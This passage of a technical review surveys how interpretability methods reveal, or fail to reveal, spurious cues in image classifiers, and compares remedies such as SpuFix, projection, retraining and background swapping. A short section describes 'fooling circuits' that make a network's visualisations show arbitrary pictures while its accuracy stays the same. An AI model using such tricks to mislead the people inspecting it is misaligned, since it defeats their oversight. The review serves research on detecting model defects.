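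Participants were right 60% of the time with no examples and between 66% and 68% of the time with every kind of example. They did no better with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Participants therefore learned fairly little from the top images about which part of a scene activates a channel. The task is harder in some respects than naming a cue, because two squares may cover parts of the same object.

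### Visualisations that deceive

In principle, feature visualisation can separate cues that appear together in photographs. The experiment with covered photographs tested this directly and found that visualisations had no clear benefit over ordinary photographs. In the study of nine networks, visualisations from robust networks, the kind used in the ImageNet searches, helped people more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped more.

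Someone with access to a network can also make its visualisations show almost anything. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes "fooling circuits", small additions to a network that replace a neuron's visualisation with an arbitrary picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*, or with the visualisation of an unrelated neuron. These additions do not change the network's accuracy on ImageNet. A visualisation is therefore weak evidence if the network comes from someone with a reason to hide what it has learned, though this does not mean that ordinary training produces such circuits.

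### Are sparse autoencoder latents easier to name correctly?

People rate latents as easier to interpret than neurons, but latents may still be hard to interpret. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a written explanation of a latent predicts where it is active. The researchers cut each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares and used a model to caption every square. They gave a language model the captions and activations for five top images, and it proposed a meaning for the latent. The language model then used that meaning to predict the latent's activation in every square of five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1.

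The researchers tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision encoder and dataset. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every autoencoder reproduced at least 89% of the variation in the activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee explainable latents. Other common measures of interpretability did not correlate well with this score either, so which autoencoder looks best can depend on the measure.

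The low scores have several possible causes. Captions leave out visual detail, and one square can contain both a bird and a branch. Many of the autoencoders were also unusually dense. About half of the latents were active at a time in one type and about a fifth in another, compared with 25 of 8,192 in Ferrando and colleagues' study. The sparsest type, with under 1% active, had average scores between 0.28 and 0.43.

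A small survey gives some reason for optimism about background latents. Most of the 16 participants gave two latents the same meanings as the language model did, "branches" and "water". They found it harder to predict where the latents would be active. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

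Colin and colleagues tested latents from six vision transformers on a larger group of 377 people. Participants saw a visualisation and nine top images with heatmaps, then either clicked where the latent would be active in a new photograph or described it in words. On the clicking task, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect answer scores 100, participants scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled ones. Across the six models, people did better when latents were active in small, distinct regions. Backgrounds often fill much of the image, so latents for backgrounds may be among the harder ones to interpret.

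Different people's descriptions of the same latent also agreed least for DINOv2. Yet participants were more confident in their descriptions for DINOv2 than for any other model.

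## Do explanations help people notice a spurious cue they were not told about?

Researchers who show that an explanation reveals a spurious cue usually know the cue beforehand or ask viewers directly whether a highlighted region belongs to the object. An engineer who receives a finished network has no such help and must notice from the explanations alone that something is wrong. Experiments on this task have mostly had discouraging results, but these results apply to some kinds of explanation more than others.

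### Do the maps depend on the network?

An explanation can't reveal what a network has learned if it would look the same for an untrained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an ImageNet network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output down, and recomputed the attribution maps after each step. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and drops negative values, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also hardly changed. Maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change.

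In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so its maps looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing useful.

Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. A black pixel has a value of 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient is. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up in the map of any network. Integrated gradients, a popular method of this kind, still showed the outline of a junco after researchers randomised several blocks of the network, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

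*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends on the images. In tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Even if a map passes because it depends on the network, it may not help anyone find a defect.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

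In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. To make a network rely on a spurious cue, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

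To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigns to the cue's class. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays changes 90 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

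They then compared attribution maps using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. There are three main measures:

- *Known-cue detection* compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on images without the cue. It represents a viewer who doesn't know the cue and has no image of it. A high value is bad, because the spurious network's maps look normal.
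- *False alarm* compares the two networks' maps on images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network then also seems to rely on the cue.

The results for hand X-rays were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-cue detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
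| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-cue detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was present, but none did so for the blur. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag and worst on the other two measures.

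Even when a gradient map highlights the tag, this is weak evidence that the network relies on it. On dog photographs with a tag, the normal network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 for the spurious network.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning when the cue is unknown. The cause-for-concern values clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. For the tag, the other methods' values were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two networks' maps differed. But the maps of two normal networks with different starting weights might differ just as much, and the table doesn't include that comparison. An engineer with only one network also has no normal network to compare it with.

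The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation, one of which was TCAV. A user supplies pictures of a concept, and TCAV measures how strongly the logit of a class responds to it. When the researchers supplied pictures of the spurious cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly.

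Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. When a test image had a tag, the most influential training images included more tagged ones for the spurious network than for the normal network. But someone would first have to choose a tagged test image and then notice what the influential images had in common.

Researchers can avoid naming concepts in advance by cutting images into segments and treating each kind of segment as a candidate concept. However, the segmentation software isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

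### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and gave the other no warning. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
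|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject it.

Among participants who were not warned, all three explanations still lowered the spurious network's median rating from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. Participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3, so they may have become more cautious about both networks. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the spurious network scored one point lower than the normal one. This suggests that participants were somewhat suspicious, but not enough to keep a defective classifier out of use.

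### A classifier in place of the viewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They replace the human viewer with a second classifier, which receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal network.

For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

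The score has a basis in information theory. A perfect classifier's average error, measured in bits, would be 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were imperfect, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. Integrated gradients produced the heatmaps, and the "concepts" column refers to a method that detects simple properties, such as shape, in a network's activations.

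| Dataset and cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The score was generally lowest for images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, but it was still above 50%. With heatmaps of flat shapes, the classifier was right 59–69% of the time on such images. With heatmaps of 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

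They also show that the earlier similarity measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965 for known-cue detection and 0.996 for both other measures, but the second classifier's accuracy on them was 51%.

Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which relied on the cue it would be tested on. The cue could be absent from the image, but it had to be known in advance to train those 70 networks, and an engineer can't do that for a cue nobody has thought of. The experiment shows that the explanations contain information about the cue, at least for simple shapes, while Adebayo and colleagues' study shows that people given one explanation at a time mostly fail to use such information.

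### Do people object to a repeated background?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people to identify which attributes of artificial images mattered to a network. People did better with a simple display of images and the network's predictions than with concept-based explanations. They did about as well with the simple display as with counterfactuals, which are altered images that show what would change the prediction, though counterfactuals helped with some attributes.

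*Two4Two* (2021) describes such a display, a grid of 30 rows and five columns in which each column covers a range of classifier scores. Users can look down a column to see what its images have in common and across the columns to see what changes. Sorting images by a feature's activation uses the same principle.

People may see a repeated background and not regard it as a problem. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people images of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. Beside each image were five others that supposedly activated the AI similarly. Either all five matched the original in some respect, such as the person's distance from the tracks, or only two or three did. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

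| What the five images shared or varied | Same | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants never rated the AI higher when the backgrounds in its images varied, though they should have, because an AI that recognises danger should not need a particular background. When the distance varied, they preferred the AI whose images all had the same background. Of the 59 participants, 40 showed no clear preference about the background overall, 14 preferred it to stay the same and five preferred it to vary.

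An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether each property was relevant to danger, not whether the AI was using it. The participants were novices and rated a simulated AI, so the result may not hold for engineers searching for defects. But real backgrounds would be harder to notice, because a feature for rural scenery has top images from many different places.

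A poor explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

### Language models as inspectors

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to inspect heatmaps. They trained a network on knee X-rays in which half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones had an "L" or "R" tag. Their method divides each heatmap into regions, and the language model flags those it classifies as irrelevant to the diagnosis. Of the regions GPT-4o flagged, 87% contained part of a tag, compared with 42% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 100% for GPT-5. This measure doesn't count the tags that a model missed.

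As part of the method, Koebler and colleagues also choose which images to inspect. They assume that cues like the tag are easy to learn, so they select the training images on which the network is most confident. Tags appeared in 56% of these images, compared with 25% of a random sample and 2% of the images on which the network was least confident.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model agent to run experiments on vision models. The agent retrieves the images with the highest scores for a class, proposes a cue, then generates or edits images to check whether the cue changes the score. If its explanation predicts the scores poorly, it starts again. It found that classroom backgrounds raised CLIP's score for "teacher" and that crosswalks raised the score for pedestrians in YOLOv8, an object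 detector.

The researchers tested the agent on 130 artificial models with planted dependences on cues such as the colour or material of an object, its background, and the age or gender of the person using it. A language model judged which descriptions best matched the planted dependence. For strong dependences, it chose the agent's descriptions 59–62% of the time over those of three simpler methods, one of which only described the highest-scoring images. The agent's experiments therefore improved the descriptions only modestly. In ten further models with two planted cues, the agent found both in 80% of the models that required both together, but in only 20% of those where either one was enough, probably because it stopped looking after finding the first.

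Explanations can also mislead language models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers to questions about images fixed and varied the explanations. Ordinary plausible explanations misled the 14 models tested about as much, on average, as deliberately persuasive ones. This is a risk for Koebler and colleagues' method, in which a second language model turns the first one's written assessment into a verdict.

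Written explanations can also increase people's trust in a model's predictions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) added text by GPT-5.6 Sol to seven explanation graphics, including a heatmap of a circuit board. On a five-point scale, 128 participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and their average trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The study did not test whether participants could spot a defective model, and trusting such a model more would be harmful.

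### How far does the negative result reach?

Adebayo and colleagues' result applies most directly to people who inspect explanations one image at a time and may never see an image with the cue. Feeders, for example, appear in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, so the probability that five random ones all lack a feeder is 0.85⁵, or 44%. For a cue in 1% of a class's images, the probability is 95%. But if a feature responds mainly to the cue, the five images that activate it most all contain the cue, however rare it is.

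Sorting therefore answers the part of the objection about finding the right images. It helped reveal feeders and graffiti in ImageNet, and clustering attribution maps revealed the blue padding beside aeroplanes, which the researchers had not suspected. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) goes further by ranking the candidates. Its method extracts recurring patterns from a network's activations and looks for those that tend to get stronger when one corrects a missed example of the class and weaker when one corrects a false detection. It needs no list of suspected cues, but it does need labelled images on which the network makes mistakes.

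Someone still has to recognise the cue as spurious. The crowd workers who labelled ImageNet features had to say whether each highlighted region was part of the object, whereas Müller and Klausing's participants only rated how well the AI had done. The workers' question mentioned no particular cue but did direct their attention to the possibility of one. Asking it about every feature is probably safer than asking whether the explanations look reasonable.

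Sorting images by activation within a class also fails if every image has the cue, because the images with the highest and lowest activations both show it. Comparing the class with others can help if people can see the cue.

Cues without a distinct location are the hardest to notice. If a network relies on a blurred background, a perfect attribution map would highlight the background, and a viewer might conclude that the network uses the scenery. Sorting images by activation could bring the blurred photographs to the top, but the viewer would still have to notice the blur rather than some object in the scene. Low-activating images of the same class would make the blur easier to notice if their backgrounds were similar but sharp.

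An attribution map may look correct when the spurious cue is skin tone. A network that diagnoses skin lesions should use the skin, so a bright patch there raises no suspicion, even if the network is responding to the skin's colour. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises most analyses of attribution maps for assuming that people can see the cue. Its method compares the regions a network uses across a whole dataset with those used by a second network trained to predict a sensitive attribute. Nobody has to spot the cue by eye, but someone must first choose the attribute and have labels for it.

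Researchers can also test such cues by editing images, since changing a colour or a person's apparent age doesn't require a map. Li and colleagues' agent can propose these edits itself, but its proposals depend on the associations its language model has learned. It did worse when a planted dependence contradicted a common association, as in an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men.

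## How can a model be made to ignore a spurious feature?

After identifying a spurious feature, engineers can edit the trained network, retrain its last layer, or train the whole network on different images. These methods differ in how much effort they take and which mistakes they correct. A network that relies on feeders to recognize hummingbirds may label an empty feeder "hummingbird", or miss a hummingbird when no feeder is in view. A method that corrects one of these errors may not correct the other.

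### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds, the dataset mentioned earlier in which most birds appear on a matching background. Sagawa and colleagues, who released it in 2020, pasted birds onto pictures of land or water. The training set contains four groups of very different sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
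| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%, but it would mislabel every bird in the two small groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four groups' accuracies, which would be zero for this network.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its overall accuracy was 93.6% and its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. When they left the 240 images in the two small groups out of the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%.

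Waterbirds has two limitations as a test. Every image contains a bird, so the dataset can't show whether a network would label an empty pond "waterbird". Because the backgrounds are pasted in, ignoring them doesn't lower a network's accuracy once the planted correlation is gone, whereas in real photographs a lake is some evidence of a duck.

### Subtracting a component's contribution

Neuhaus and colleagues developed a remedy called SpuFix from their decomposition of the logit. In that decomposition, αₗ(x) is the amount by which component l raises or lowers the logit of class k, compared with its average over the class. If Sₖ is the set of components that people have judged spurious for the class, the corrected logit is

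fₖ(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0), summed over the components l in Sₖ

In the earlier example, the first component contributed 7 to photograph A and −1.4 to photograph B. If this component is spurious, SpuFix lowers A's total from 12 to 5 and leaves B's at 4. Removing the negative contribution as well would raise B's total to 5.4 because the photograph lacks the cue.

Because αₗ measures a difference from the average, SpuFix works best on cues that appear in a minority of the class's photographs. Suppose a feeder always adds 10 to the logit of "hummingbird", and one component captures exactly this effect. If 15% of the photographs show a feeder, the average contribution is 1.5, so SpuFix removes 8.5 of the 10. If 90% show one, the average is 9, so SpuFix removes only 1.

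The components come from a robust network, and another network has different neurons. To transfer the correction, the researchers look for a matching direction in the second network. For each training image x of the class, let d(x) be the second network's list of contributions to the logit, minus the average list for the class. The matching direction is

b = Σ αₗ(x) d(x), summed over the class's training images and scaled to length 1

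In this sum, images with more of the cue than usual have positive weights and images with less have negative weights. The result, b, is the direction along which the second network's contributions vary most closely with the cue. The researchers then remove positive contributions along b, adjusting the calculation if a class has several such directions that are not perpendicular. This requires no retraining and no labels beyond the original judgements.

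They tested the correction on Spurious ImageNet, their benchmark of photographs that show a cue without the object:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
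| BEiT-L/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The robust network improved far more than the others, partly because the researchers had chosen the benchmark's photographs from those with the highest αₗ, the quantity that SpuFix removes. The smaller gains for the other networks are a better guide to what engineers can expect. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for every ImageNet model, which is reasonable because it has almost no downside, but it leaves most of the problem in the stronger networks.

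They regard even the robust network's 0.6-point drop in accuracy as a good sign, because some of the new errors are on test images where cropping has removed the object. The earlier correct answers on those images had therefore come from the background.

### Projecting out a direction

Anders and colleagues remove a cue from the activations themselves. They take images of one class, some with a watermark and some without, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at a chosen layer. The direction v in which this classifier separates them, scaled to length 1, represents the watermark. If z is the average activation of the clean images, the corrected activation is

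a′ = a − (v · (a − z)) v

This moves every image to the same position along v without changing its position in any perpendicular direction. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1). An image with a watermark at (5, 5) differs from z by (3, 4), which is 5 units along v, so the correction moves it to (2, 1). A clean image at (2.8, 0.4) differs from z by (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, so it stays where it is.

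The method assumes that the network represents everything else in directions perpendicular to v. A clean image of a carton might be at (3, 2) because of the shape of its box. It is then 1.4 units along v, so the correction moves it to (2.16, 0.88) and removes real evidence of a carton.

In one test, the spurious cue was the mannequin heads in photographs of stoles. The researchers added the direction for heads to the activations of images from 100 ImageNet classes. At one intermediate layer of VGG-16, this lowered the average logit of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1, and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. With the projection in place, the correct class averaged 0.87 and "stole" averaged 0.11. On unaltered images, the projection changed average logits by no more than 0.03.

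This test is partly circular, because the projection removes the same direction that the researchers had added. They acknowledge this, and they also examined attribution maps of photographs with natural cues. In most of their examples, the cue became less important after the projection. Projecting at early layers worked better for borders and other cues with a fixed position, and projecting at later layers for mannequin heads and bare upper bodies.

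The method can also remove the wrong feature. In one case, some photographs of stoles have rounded corners, and all of these show the same person in the same blue stole, so the linear classifier can't separate the corners from the garment. When the researchers applied the projection at a late layer, the blue stole became less important and the rounded corners became more important.

### Ablating concepts with a transcoder

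Engineers can also remove a cue by ablating the latents that represent it. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, do this with a transcoder, which uses a few active latents to predict the output of a network block from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In their version, each layer's latents also help predict the outputs of later layers, which lets researchers trace how latents influence each other.

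They applied this to a CLIP transformer with a linear classifier trained on Waterbirds. They first found the latents that mattered for training images with water backgrounds, and then those that mattered for images with land backgrounds. Latents on both lists probably represent birds, so they kept them. They set those on only one list to their average values:

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
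|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 48% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| Transcoder | 95% | 71% |
| Randomly chosen active latents | 100% | 22% |

SpLiCE expresses CLIP's final output as a combination of words, and a person then removes the words that describe land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The transcoder did better without anyone naming a cue. However, Chen and colleagues needed images with known backgrounds to build the two lists, so someone must already suspect that the model relies on the background.

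The table includes only two of the four groups, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Ablation can make a classifier favor one answer overall. Ablating random latents made the classifier answer "landbird" more often, which raised accuracy on landbirds and lowered it on waterbirds. The transcoder's results changed in the opposite direction, so part of its gain could come from the classifier answering "waterbird" more often. If so, accuracy on landbirds over water would have fallen, but Chen and colleagues don't report that figure.

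They also propose finding spurious cues without labelled backgrounds, by looking for latents that are strongly connected to the class's latent but rarely active at the same time as it. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this pointed to graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. The method would miss a cue that appears in nearly every photograph of a class, because the two latents would often be active together.

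### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on backgrounds has often learned to detect the object too, but its last layer gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%. When the training data contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the method scored only 15.1%, well below ordinary training.

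Most datasets have no labels for such groups. Moayeri and colleagues replace them with the activations of features that people have already judged spurious. If S is the set of spurious features for a class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on image x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that feature's mean and standard deviation over the class, the image's spuriosity is

spuriosity(x) = average over i in S of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

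Suppose a class has two spurious features. An image has a value of 5 on the first, which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and a value of 2 on the second, which has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The two terms are (5 − 3)/1 = 2 and (2 − 4)/2 = −1, so the image's spuriosity is their average, 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a feature with large values from dominating the ranking. For the class "otter", the highest-ranked images show otters in water and the lowest-ranked images show otters on land.

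The spurious gap is the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images of each class. The researchers measured it for 89 models on the 357 ImageNet classes with a known spurious feature. All the models did worse on the low-ranked images, where the cues were weak, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. CLIP models did better on these images than their accuracy on high-ranked ones would suggest, and adversarially robust models did worse than theirs would suggest.

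The variance of the gap was about three times as large between classes as between models. Models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that biases depend far more on the training data than on the training method. The evidence is indirect, because nearly all the models had been trained on ImageNet, so the data varied very little compared with the method. Some low-ranked images may also be hard for other reasons, such as an unusual pose, which would give every model a gap on the same classes. But the conclusion agrees with the finding on Spurious ImageNet that pretraining on a larger dataset reduced reliance on spurious cues.

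To reduce the gap, the researchers retrained the last layers of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. They stopped when the gap fell below five points. The retraining took minutes on one graphics processor, narrowed the gaps by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. Neither did retraining on images that the model had misclassified, which also lowered accuracy more.

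The arithmetic of training suggests that this remedy mostly corrects one kind of error. If pₖ is the probability that the network gives class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then the rate at which the training error changes with a weight is

∂error/∂wₖⱼ = (pₖ − yₖ) φⱼ(x)

If the feeder feature φⱼ is 0 on an image, the image has no effect on the feeder's weights. Images of hummingbirds without feeders can therefore raise the bill's weight, but they can't lower the feeder's. The network should get better at recognising hummingbirds without a feeder, but it may still label an empty feeder "hummingbird". Lowering the feeder's weight requires images that show a feeder under another label, just as Waterbirds includes landbirds against water backgrounds.

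### Penalising attribution outside the object

Instead of correcting a finished network, engineers can tell it during training where to look. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for attribution in regions that should not matter. In a general form, the quantity to minimise is

classification error + λ Σₚ o(p) A(p)²

where A(p) is the attribution of pixel p, o(p) is 1 outside the object and 0 inside it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the surroundings have attributions of 3 and 1 at two pixels and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is 10λ, and the network can reduce it only by making its output less sensitive to those pixels. This requires an outline of the object, or of the cue, for the training images.

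The penalty acts on the attribution map, which may not reflect what the network uses. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that one can alter a network so that its maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same. They conclude that a penalty on explanations does not guarantee that the network has stopped using a cue. A penalty on maps computed at a late layer may also miss information about the background that is already stored at the object's position, where the penalty doesn't apply.

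Some cues cover the object or have no location, such as the colour cast of a scanner. For these, one can penalise a direction instead of a region. As Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, this method uses the same direction v as the projection and adds a penalty of

λ (v · ∇ₐf)²

where ∇ₐf is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations. The penalty is zero when a small step along v has no effect on the output. Engineers can apply it to selected classes, whereas a projection changes the activations for all of them.

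Core risk minimisation, which Singla and colleagues introduced with the full version of Salient ImageNet, trains networks to predict a class from its core regions. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 12 points on images with noise outside those regions and did not lower accuracy on clean images. The network can therefore classify images with damaged surroundings, but an intact, misleading background might still affect it.

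### Training on altered images

A cue that appears equally often in every class does not help the network predict the label. Anders and colleagues copied watermarks and other artefacts from the classes where they had found them onto training images from other classes, and continued training. When they tested the network on images that all had the artefact, accuracy clearly improved for the Chinese watermark on cartons and the cut lines on jigsaw puzzles. It hardly changed for the watermark on garbage trucks, which had done little harm to begin with. Accuracy on ordinary images did not visibly fall.

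Roder and Schweighofer apply the same idea to whole backgrounds. They label the squares of a coarse grid as object or background in a few hundred images, 287 for Waterbirds, and train a small network to label the rest. An image generator fills the hole each object leaves. During training, the program resizes, moves and rotates each object, then pastes it onto the background of a randomly chosen image. To mix the backgrounds evenly, it first picks a class at random and then an image from that class, so nobody has to label the backgrounds.

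The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with and without the two small groups in the training set. Group DRO, another method by Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest error. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method also alters images but uses exact outlines of all the objects.

| Method | With the small groups | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
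| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

Background swapping works almost as well when the small groups are missing, because it creates images that belong to them. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting can only give more weight to existing images. Common ways of altering images, such as blending two photographs or changing their colours, lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% when the small groups were missing.

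The quality of the filled-in background mattered little, since filling the hole with the image's average colour instead of using the generator lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. The object labels mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers marked only squares that lay entirely within the bird, but hardly changed when they marked every square that touched it. This is probably because the narrower labels leave pieces of the bird in the background, which the program then combines with a different bird.

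Results on other datasets were more mixed. On the easiest version of Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes, background swapping scored 88.9% in the worst group, about the same as ordinary training (89.1%). On the hardest version, it scored 64.3%, above ordinary training (51.3%) but below CLIP without further training (79.9%). On a set of generated pictures of vehicles, it raised the worst-group score from 9.5% to 87.2%.

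A multimodal model can also be told to ignore the background. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% in the worst group of Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer report that it did much worse without the instruction. Even with it, the model scored lower than the ResNet-50 with ordinary training on Waterbirds.

### How the remedies compare

Delzer and Bender tested five remedies under conditions much harsher than those of Waterbirds. They used nine versions of five datasets, including faces with watermarks and tissue images whose colour cast differed between two hospitals. Most versions had only 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training images and two validation images in each of the smallest groups. All the remedies started from the same trained networks.

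The remedies were deep feature reweighting, Group DRO, the projection, the penalty on a direction, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). In CFKD, a generator makes small, realistic changes to each image until the network's answer changes. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if making a watermark bolder changes the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the person is still not smiling, so the altered image goes into the training set with its original label.

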